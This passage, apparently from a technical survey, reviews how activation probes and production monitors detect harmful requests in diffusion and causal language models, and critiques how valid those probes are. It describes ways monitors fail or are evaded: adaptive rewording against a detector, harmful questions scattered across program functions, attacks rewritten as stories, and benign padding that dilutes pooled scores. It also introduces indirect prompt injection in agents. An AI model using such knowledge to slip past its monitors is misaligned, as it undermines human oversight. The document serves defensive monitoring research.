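The response probe becomes less effective as the number of placeholders grows. On mixed prompts, attack success with this probe alone was 1.14% with 64 placeholders, 6.29% with 256 and 12.00% with 512. Without a detector, attack success stayed between 96% and 98%, so the model's behaviour doesn't explain the rise. Averaging over more positions may dilute the signal. The probe was trained on replies of 256 placeholders, but a length mismatch alone would not explain why it did best with 64.

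Hazimeh and colleagues also checked whether the response probe merely detects that LLaDA is about to refuse. They grouped the probe's scores by the kind of request and by what LLaDA eventually did.

| Request and outcome | Number | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 710 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| Harmful, answered | 1,575 | 0.9984 | 0.81 |
| Harmless, refused | 22 | 0.0079 | 0.26 |
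| Harmless, answered | 698 | 0.0000 | 0.02 |

The median scores follow harmfulness rather than refusal. Mean scores are higher for refused requests among both harmful and harmless requests, which suggests that refusal also contributes, but only 22 harmless requests were refused. In decoders, Zhao and colleagues found that states after the request group mainly by whether the model refuses. The two results are compatible because Hazimeh and colleagues trained their probe on harm labels, so it could detect harmfulness even if refusal accounted for more of the variation in those states.

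The attacks in the main test did not adapt to the detector. When an attacker could see ReFuse's score and keep rewording the request, at least one version succeeded for 11.11% of the harmful goals after nine rounds. The study didn't test attackers with access to the probes, who might do better.

ReFuse adds little time. Generation takes 128 steps in these tests, and the pass with 256 placeholders is already the first of them, so the detector adds only the pass over the prompt.

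### When in the denoising process to read

Hazimeh and colleagues read the response probe before the first token appears, but they also trained probes at other steps. A probe that worked well at one step could do much worse at another. Training on a mixture of the first 16 steps gave the best results on the empty reply, better than a mixture of all 128. Choosing a step therefore resembles choosing a layer, because the signal may be present throughout but one fixed direction doesn't detect it equally well everywhere.

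Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Token Positions*) tracked refusals during denoising in LLaDA and Dream. They examined which words the model predicted for each position rather than probing its hidden states. "Sorry" and "can't" were the top prediction most often within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of reply positions.

Refusal words appear near the start of LLaDA's replies partly because nearly all of its refusals of plain harmful requests open with the same apology. The step at which the model fills in these words is more informative than their position, because a diffusion model could fill in the opening of a reply at any step.

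Wang and colleagues inserted a refusal phrase into the reply before the first denoising step and varied its position, to separate the effects of time and position. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from the base models.

| Place of the refusal phrase | LLaDA, base | Dream, base |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86.3 | 66.5 |
| Start of the reply | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| A quarter of the way in | 35.1 | 35.8 |
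| Halfway | 35.5 | 48.6 |
| Three quarters of the way in | 41.9 | 60.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that early steps affect safety wherever the refusal phrase appears. This fits the results for LLaDA, where even a late phrase halved the rate, but in Dream a phrase three quarters of the way into the answer made little difference. The phrase might also have made the automatic judge more likely to rate the whole answer as safe.

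A further test varied the step at which a refusal word was fixed in place. The word was fixed if it was the top prediction at any position in that step. Doing this in the first few steps made the base models safer, but after step 8 the benefit was mostly gone.

Refusal words also appeared during most unsafe generations. Wang and colleagues counted a generation as having a refusal signal if, at any step, a word from a refusal list was the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions. They found a signal in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, compared with 100% of safe answers in both models. The signal lasted longer in safe answers, where its longest unbroken run averaged 21.3 steps in LLaDA and 18.8 in Dream, compared with 7.4 and 4.9 in unsafe answers.

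The 96% and 98% probably make the models look closer to refusing than they were. Dream's refusal list includes words such as "really" and "information", and a single appearance of any listed word counts. Even so, the result is a reason not to use a monitor that raises an alarm at the first refusal word. Tracking how long the signal lasts would separate safe from unsafe answers better, but the monitor would have to wait several steps.

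Checking for harm later also leaves less of the reply to change. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), attack success was 59.3% when the defence checked a quarter of the way through generation and 76% when it checked at the end. These figures depend on how much of the reply the defence can still correct as well as how well it detects harm, so they don't show that harm is easier to detect early. A detector that rejects the request outright doesn't need to correct the reply, so it doesn't have this problem.

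Because refusal words are concentrated in the opening positions, a response probe that uses only those positions might keep a stronger signal in long replies. The mean over a 256-token reply gives the first 20 or so positions only about 8% of the weight. A probe on the opening positions might also detect refusal more and harmfulness less, so it would need the same check on harmful requests that the model answers.

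### Newer models with narrower masks

LLaDA-8B and Dream are no longer typical. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, note that nearly all large diffusion models now work in blocks, usually of 4 to 32 tokens. Block designs write one block after another, and their masks differ in how they treat the prompt:

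| Mask | What a prompt position can use | What a placeholder in the current block can use |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence (LLaDA-8B, Dream) | The whole prompt and reply | The whole prompt and reply |
| Block-causal (LLaDA2.1) | Its own block and earlier blocks | Its own block and everything before it |
| Context-causal | Itself and earlier positions | Its own block and everything before it |
| Strictly causal (FLUID) | Itself and earlier positions | Itself and earlier positions |

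*Don't Commit Alone* (2026) describes the block-causal mask of LLaDA2.1. With blocks of four tokens, the opening template tokens at positions 1 to 3 of the earlier prompt could use only one word of the request, "How". With blocks of 32, the entire prompt would fit into one block, so those tokens could reflect all of it. In some newer models, Shnaidman and colleagues' result for pre-instruction tokens may therefore hold for short prompts but not for long ones.

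Under a context-causal mask, prompt tokens can't attend to later tokens, just as in a decoder. Only the block that the model is currently writing has bidirectional attention. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) prefers this mask for turning a decoder into a diffusion model because it did better than the block-causal mask on mathematics and coding after brief training.

The empty reply is a safer place to probe because its placeholders can attend to the whole prompt under all four masks. A block model would at first give the response probe only 4 to 32 placeholders instead of 256, but they would be at the start of the reply, where refusal signals are strongest. No study here has tested a harm probe on these placeholders.

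FLUID, the model in *From AR to Diffusion* (2026), combines diffusion training with a strictly causal mask. This makes it possible to separate the effects of the training method and the mask, both of which differ between LLaDA and ordinary decoders. Researchers could give two copies of one decoder the same diffusion training, one with a causal mask and one with a bidirectional mask, and train the same kind of harm probe on each. Any difference in where the probes work would come from the mask.

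## Tests of whether probes read intent, and whether the model uses it

Most of the harm probes described so far were trained on harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so a probe that separates the two at a given position may be detecting differences in wording, format or topic. Even if it detects harm, the model may not use the information at that position.

### Control tasks and selectivity

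Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. Their main task was to label each word with its part of speech. In the matching control task, each distinct word gets a random label instead, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar is no help with these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

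selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose every request in a set ends in "process", "neighbour", "engine" or "dog", and a coin toss for each word gives the label 1 to "process" and "dog" and 0 to the other two. A probe at position 10 gets 95% of the harm labels and 90% of the coin-toss labels right, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 5 points. A probe at position 15 gets 93% and 60%, so its selectivity is 33 points. The probe at position 10 is more accurate on the harm labels, but it could owe most of that accuracy to recognising the last word.

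Hewitt and Liang found a reversal of this kind between two layers of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. From the first layer to the second, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 points. The kind of probe affected selectivity even more. On the first layer, a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy but also got 92.8% of the random labels right, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

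Low selectivity doesn't always mean that a probe is bad. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that got 74% of the random labels right. It would have ranked last by selectivity among the probes compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

For harm probes, the bigger worry is that high selectivity can mislead. A control task measures how easily a probe can memorise words, not which cue it learned. A probe that detected only final punctuation could label nearly every AdvBench and Alpaca prompt correctly and do no better than chance on random word labels, so its selectivity would be excellent.

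### False Sense of Security

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested harm probes more directly in *False Sense of Security*. They used seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts came from seven harmful datasets and four harmless ones, with at most 500 from each. Their probe was a support vector machine on the last token's state in the last layer.

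When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probe's accuracy was above 98%. The probe was then trained on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, and tested on three datasets not used in training. The table shows the percentage of prompts it flagged as harmful.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
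| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

A badly placed threshold could explain some of these failures, if the scores shifted but harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones. It can't explain the result for the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions in the 70-billion-parameter model, which flagged harmless prompts about ten times as often as harmful ones. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would behave like this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions.

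Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. On test prompts from the training datasets, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. So words and short phrases are enough to separate the datasets, though this doesn't prove that the probes rely on them.

To find out, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes should have judged these cleaned prompts harmless, but across models and datasets they did so for only 8% to 37% of them. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their phrasing, and accuracy recovered. These are the results for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set:

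| Model | Original, % correct | Cleaned, % judged harmless | Cleaned and paraphrased, % judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are safe. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

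The cleaned prompts are strong evidence about these probes but weaker evidence about the hidden states, because the training data gave the probes no reason to ignore phrasing. A probe trained on "bomb" and "bread" versions of the same sentences would have to rely on something other than phrasing. The paraphrasing test also needed to include harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way. If paraphrasing pushes every prompt towards the harmless side, the recovery is weak evidence of what the probe can distinguish. Some cleaned prompts may also have been odd enough to confuse the probe, because GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements and was given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example.

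Probes on the first layer scored 94% to 98% within the training datasets, compared with more than 99% for probes on the middle and last layers. When trained on BeaverTailsEval and tested on AdvBench, probes on all three layers failed, with accuracy between 23% and 46%. Probes could therefore score well at every layer on familiar datasets without showing where the model represents harm.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to detect it. But they asked about prompts from the original datasets, where word counts can also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and not about the cleaned prompts.

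Asking the model to classify a message may also change what it computes. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message and read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. An instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the probe's AUROC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B. Asking for a choice between "A" and "B", without explaining either, worked about as well in Llama and Gemma. The gain therefore came mostly from the request to classify. They don't claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself.

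### What survives the objection

Llorente-Saguer's results look like a direct rebuttal. Directions fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca transferred to two unseen harmful datasets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Averaged over 12 models, AUROC against Alpaca was 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench. Against XSTest's safe but alarming prompts, it was higher, at 0.979 and 0.975.

That last result is suspicious, because safe prompts that sound alarming should be harder to tell from harmful ones than ordinary instructions are. The format may make the task easier, since many XSTest prompts are questions and AdvBench prompts are commands. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) provides evidence for this. Classifiers that used only words or short strings of letters, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, separated AdvBench from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987. XSTest's safe prompts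 are therefore a weak test when the harmful prompts come from another dataset.

XSTest also contains unsafe prompts written with the same alarming words as the safe ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used both the safe and unsafe prompts, and always tested on types of prompt left out of the probe's training data. Schwarz collected 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic in a similar form. The table compares probes with text-only classifiers on these tests. The matched-pair rows use the main set of 70 pairs.

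| Test | Study | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench against safe XSTest prompts | Schwarz | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| Unsafe against safe XSTest prompts | *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* | 0.878–0.931 | 0.728 |
| Toxic against alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, after training on XSTest | *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* | 0.669–0.840 | 0.640 |
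| Matched pairs, after training on AdvBench and Alpaca | Schwarz | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Matched pairs, after training on other matched pairs | Schwarz | 0.980–0.995 | 0.954–0.955 |

The probes beat the text-only classifiers in every row, so hidden states contain information that word counts miss. The margin on XSTest is the most convincing, because it appeared in every test group for all four models. On OR-Bench, the margin for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.03, which is within the uncertainty.

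A probe can score the harmful request in each pair above the harmless one and still be useless as a filter. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 8, and those about lock-picking score 5 and 4, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful lock-picking request also blocks the harmless malware request. In Schwarz's tests, the harmful request scored higher in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. But at the thresholds chosen on AdvBench, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probes seem to respond strongly to the topic and more weakly to what the person asks for.

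Schwarz had more success with a mean-difference direction, corrected for the spread within each class and fitted on about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories. It reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the same 70 pairs in three models, without training on any of them. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from AdvBench and Alpaca, or from the simpler readout, rather than from the hidden states.

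Language models wrote the matched pairs and Schwarz reviewed them by hand, but the two halves must still differ in wording in some regular way, because a word-based classifier trained on some of the pairs reached 0.955 on the others.

The objection therefore defeats the claim that near-perfect accuracy on the usual datasets shows a representation of intent, but not the weaker claim that harm is partly readable beyond the words. Location claims suffer more, because most comparisons of positions and layers used the usual datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows how unstable these comparisons can be. Fomin trained probes on a benchmark of 18 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time for testing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out datasets. The best position depended on the dataset:

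| Left-out dataset | Accuracy at the last token of the user's message | Accuracy at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 43% | 65% |
| llmail (prompt injections) | 71% | 29% |

A study that used only one of these datasets would confidently recommend the wrong position for the other.

### Readable and used are different properties

The clearest demonstration comes from images. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer with bidirectional attention between image patches. They fine-tuned it to count between 1 and 10 black shapes, which it learned to do without error. Like BERT, it has a special classification token that collects information for the answer.

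They trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens, and used activation patching to test which tokens the model relies on. Patching copies the state of one token at one layer from one image's run into another's, then lets the remaining layers run as usual. For example, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square. Copying the square's middle-layer state from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the square is the same in both images.

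| Layers | Shape tokens: probe | Shape tokens: patching | Classification token: probe | Classification token: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low accuracy | Copying in an extra shape changes the answer | Low accuracy | No change of answer |
| Middle | Weak but rising | Changes the answer | Rises above 90% | No change of answer |
| Final | Above 90% | No change of answer | Above 90% | Changes the answer |

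The shape tokens matter least in the final layers, although the probe results alone would suggest that they matter most there. Huang and Chang checked the patching pattern on 20 pairs of images, but in only one trained model.

The probe did poorly in the middle layers partly because it had to name the exact count, while patching only had to shift the answer. When the source image had four shapes, copying in the rectangle's state raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 4. A rough signal for "more shapes than this" would explain both results.

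There is no effect at the very end because information can't move from a shape token to the classification token after the last attention step. Decoders have the same limitation. Fomin's standard probe reads the final-layer state of the last token in the user's message. That state only helps predict the next token, which the template has already fixed, so the model can't use it in writing its reply.

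#### When every position holds a copy

Bidirectional attention makes this problem worse because it can spread the same information to every position. *PoWER-BERT* (Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) took a BERT model fine-tuned to judge film reviews and read the answer from other final-layer positions instead of the classification token. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 points from 92.4%. The vectors at different positions also became more alike with depth. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (Fukuhata and Kano, 2025) used the token with the largest vector and found no real loss on seven of eight language tasks. On the eighth, the sentence-implication test RTE, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 56.3%.

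In normal use, these BERT models answer from the classification token alone. Probes can also read intent from the other final-layer states, but those states don't affect the answer.

Distinguishing a redundant copy of the harm signal from an unused one may require patching several positions at once. Suppose ten positions each hold a harm signal of 1. One model refuses if the average of the ten is above 0.5, and another uses only the signal at position 10. A probe works perfectly at all ten positions in both models. Setting position 3 to 0 changes neither model's decision, since the average is still 0.9. Setting positions 1 to 9 to 0 lowers the average to 0.1, so the averaging model stops refusing, while the other model still refuses.

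Fewer positions can hold copies of information about the whole request under a causal mask. In the earlier 15-token prompt, 6 positions can, compared with all 15 under a bidirectional mask. A readable signal at the first token of an encoder or of LLaDA is therefore weaker evidence that the token has a special role than it may seem. Copies can still mislead in decoders. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged hidden states between the base and fine-tuned versions of two decoders. From layer 14 onwards, exchanging the states of the text itself had no effect, and the positions after the text carried the difference between the versions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found a similar shift in OLMo-2-13B, where patching works at the subject of a sentence in earlier layers and at the final token in later ones.

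A probe can also read a direction that the model doesn't use at that position. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small models on nested brackets. Probes could read the depth of nesting, but removing the directions they used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into simpler features and ranked them by their weight in a truth probe and by their effect on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

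The best evidence that models use their representations of harm is still the reply-inversion test by Zhao and colleagues in causal chat models. None of the encoder studies described earlier changed a hidden state and then ran the rest of the model.

### Checks for a location claim

A claim that a model represents harmful intent at a particular position and layer should pass five checks:

- Matched wording. The harmful and harmless prompts should share vocabulary, format, length and final token, and a classifier should confirm it, since Schwarz's pairs passed a human review and still differed. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started from 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a word-based classifier found hardest to tell from harmless ones.
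- Shuffled labels. The whole procedure, including the choice of layer, should give an AUROC near 0.5 on new prompts when the training labels are random. The score on the training prompts is no guide, because with 200 prompts and 896 numbers per state, a linear probe can usually fit any labels at all. If one probe covers several positions, the shuffling should take place within each position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes on reasoning steps, and the real labels beat the shuffled ones by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average.
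- A bag-of-words baseline. A classifier that only counts words should get the same training and test prompts as the probe. For position i in a decoder, the fair baseline counts only tokens 1 to i. In an encoder, every position needs the baseline for the whole text.
- Held-out sources. The test prompts should come from datasets that played no part in training or in choosing the layer. The order of the positions also has to hold across several such datasets, which it did not in Fomin's tests.
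- An intervention on the model itself. The researcher should change the state at the claimed position and layer, run the remaining layers and measure the model's answer, with a random change of the same size for comparison. Under bidirectional attention, the test should also change groups of positions, including all the others at once, to find out whether the claimed position does anything that its copies don't.

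## What activation monitors read

Some developers of chat models now run probes while their models serve users. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of their own probes. Apart from the ReFuse detector for diffusion models, which uses the states of an empty reply, the monitors described here run on causal models. They must handle prompts of up to a million tokens, conversations that change direction and unfinished replies, so the choice of which token positions to read matters more than it does for a single short request.

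### Turning many scores into one

A monitor that scores every token has to combine the scores into one decision. Suppose a probe gives the eight tokens of a prompt the scores −2, −1, 4, 3, −2, −2, −2 and −2, and the monitor raises an alarm if the combined score is above 0. There are several ways to combine them:

- **Mean.** The monitor averages all the scores.
- **Softmax-weighted mean.** Softmax turns the scores themselves into weights, so high scores count most. An attention probe also computes a weighted mean, but learns a separate direction for the weights.
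- **Maximum.** The monitor keeps only the highest score.
- **Highest rolling mean.** The monitor averages every run of neighbouring tokens (two in this example) and keeps the highest average.
- **Highest moving average.** At each token, the new average is α times the token's score plus 1 − α times the old average, starting from 0. The monitor keeps the highest value. Here α is 0.5.

The table shows what happens when harmless text follows the prompt and every added token scores −2.

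| Combined score | 8 tokens | 100 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.5 | −1.88 | −2.00 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 3.66 | 2.86 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest rolling mean | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Highest moving average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

A mean over all tokens misses the two suspicious ones even in a 100-token input. Softmax weighting detects them at that length, but in a much longer input, 900,000 small weights on the other tokens add up to far more than the two large ones.

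The other three methods ignore the padding, but they can cause more false alarms in long texts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold at random, a monitor that uses the maximum has a 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and a 59% chance of flagging one of 900,000. Averaging over neighbouring tokens lowers this risk because a single stray score has less effect.

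### Long prompts in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into this problem at Google DeepMind. Their probes read every token at one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between large blocks of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

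| Readout | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention over all tokens, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

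The results follow the same pattern as the example. Mean pooling and attention over all tokens miss most long attacks, while methods that use a maximum catch them but can flag too many harmless prompts. These figures show that the attention probe's problem is missed attacks, although the paper attributes it to excessive alarms. MultiMax applies several learned scoring functions to each token, takes the highest score from each function and adds those scores up. The moving average, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2025, uses α = 0.5, so the newest token gets half the weight and the one before it a quarter. This makes it work almost like a plain maximum.

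Kramár and colleagues chose the version with 10-token windows for further tests. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well, but training it cost 22 times as much because the hidden states for such prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

Disguised attacks remain difficult to detect. The chosen probe missed 8.6% of plain short attacks, 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 8.6%, 14% and 21% of the same three groups. The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted total of errors, in which flagging an ordinary harmless prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack, so these figures are not TPRs at 1% FPR. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

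### One read at the end of the prompt

Reading only the last token avoids combining scores, but it works only if attention has already brought the relevant information there. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared this readout with five others at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. The probes were meant to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, including medical ones, a broader category than harmful intent.

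Attention, softmax-weighted and mean pooling worked best, while the last token consistently did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires every token and that only the three best methods use them all. But a decoder's last token can also attend to the whole conversation. The choice of layer may also explain the last token's poor results. They chose layer 31 using an early probe design and kept it for every readout. That layer is only 39% of the way through the network, and the information may reach the last token later, as Bhattacharyya and Wein found in a smaller Llama model on a different task.

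Llorente-Saguer found the opposite on short requests, where the last template token gave the best results. To settle the question, researchers would need to test all the readouts on the same prompts, choosing the best layer for each.

Mean pooling may have done well because McKenzie's examples are short. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, which uses the same datasets, reports that they average about 300 tokens. Dilution would be much less of a problem at that length than in Gemini's long prompts.

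The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Handwritten tests showed that the probe relied on some shallow cues. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" but not the same question without "emergency". It also missed prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

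An operator can make the end of the prompt more informative by adding an instruction about what to detect. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that this improved probes, particularly when training data was scarce or the test data came from a different source. David and Fomin's later results agree with this finding. If the instruction follows the message, a decoder can reuse the message's stored states and compute only the instruction's tokens, but this computation must be separate from the normal reply.

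### Scores that update at every token

Monitoring the model's reply can reveal attacks hidden in the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a user scatters pieces of a harmful question through the functions of a program and asks the model to put them together. The attack often becomes easier to detect once the model starts reassembling the question in its reply.

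Their probe on Anthropic's Claude joins the hidden states from all layers into one vector at each token and computes a linear score from it. It needs special training because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges start with the same harmless 50 tokens and only one turns harmful later, the hidden states for those 50 tokens are identical under a causal mask. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a harm probability of 0.5 on those tokens, although nothing harmful has appeared yet.

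To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over the last 16 tokens and weight the training loss at position t by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all scored positions s

where z̄_t is the 16-token average and τ is 1. If three positions have averages of −3, −3 and 4, their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless beginning a low score at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, a high score gets nearly all the weight, so training strongly penalises false alarms. During use, a moving average replaces the 16-token mean because it requires storing only one number.

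They tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts by human attackers to obtain information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe may have missed more than 1.4% of them, because an attack also fails if the model doesn't give a harmful answer. The probe performed nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It performed worse when it used fewer layers.

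#### Requiring agreement between windows

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* tries to reduce false alarms caused by technical terms. Its method also joins all layers and averages scores over 16-token windows, but it trains on the mean of the eight highest-scoring windows in an exchange instead of weighting every window. A second loss term penalises uneven scores among the suspicious windows of harmless exchanges.

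Neighbouring windows overlap, so all eight windows can contain the same evidence. Suppose one token scores 40 and the others score −1. Every full 16-token window that includes the high-scoring token averages (40 − 15) / 16 ≈ 1.56. Up to 16 windows include it, so one token can account for all eight. The method therefore doesn't always require several suspicious passages, and it may work partly because training on eight windows changes the scores of individual tokens.

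The paper reports a 35.55% increase in TPR at 1% FPR over strong streaming baselines, probably in percentage points. It also reports a 16.80% increase in log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates. That figure equals the difference between the biology scores of the new method (82.15) and Anthropic's method (65.35) on Llama-3.1-8B. The relative increase would be 25.7%.

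Much of the improvement comes from one collection of biology conversations that the researchers built. On Qwen3-8B, the new method raised log-space AUROC from about 35 to 67 on that collection, but only from 87 to 94 on a mixture of human attacks and harmless WildChat conversations. In chemistry, the average gain over Anthropic's method was 1.7 to 2.8 points across three models. On McKenzie's datasets, mean, softmax-weighted or attention pooling usually performed best.

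The source of the hidden states mattered more in chemistry, where reading MLP outputs instead of the residual stream raised log-space AUROC by 7 to 12 points. Probes still raised false alarms on conversations about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which players spread a disease.

### Learning which tokens and layers to use

Meyoyan and Del Corro let the probe learn which tokens and layers to use. They first combine the token vectors within each layer of Llama-3.2-3B, which gives 29 vectors, including one from before the first layer. They then combine those 29 vectors into one and apply a linear classifier.

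The simplest version uses fixed mean or maximum pooling in both steps. A second version learns a weight for each token and then for each layer:

s_i = tanh(w·h_i), weight_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), summed over all tokens or layers j

The third uses multi-head attention to exchange information between tokens, and then between layers, before pooling. The table shows F1 scores as percentages on WildGuardMix and on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users.

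| Readout | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Learned weights | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head attention | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

Learned selection helps most when the test data comes from a new source. However, the multi-head version has 35 million trainable parameters and is not a linear probe, so its higher score is weak evidence that harmfulness is linearly readable from more tokens or layers. F1 doesn't show how well any of the versions would work at a 1% false positive rate.

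In the second version, Meyoyan and Del Corro found that the layer weights for prompts classified as toxic were spread over layers 17 to 28, and they conclude that the safety signal is distributed across layers. But the formula prevents any one layer from dominating. Since tanh gives values between −1 and 1, the largest weight can be at most e² (about 7.4) times the smallest, so none of the 29 layers can get more than 21% of the total weight.

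The limit also applies to tokens. In a 1,000-token prompt, a single token can get at most 0.7% of the weight, so this version might miss a short harmful request in a long document for much the same reason that mean pooling does.

### Instructions hidden in an agent's context

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as email or web search, and acts on the results. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in one of those results. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained such instructions. The training labels record only whether the instructions were present, not whether the agent obeyed them or what the user intended.

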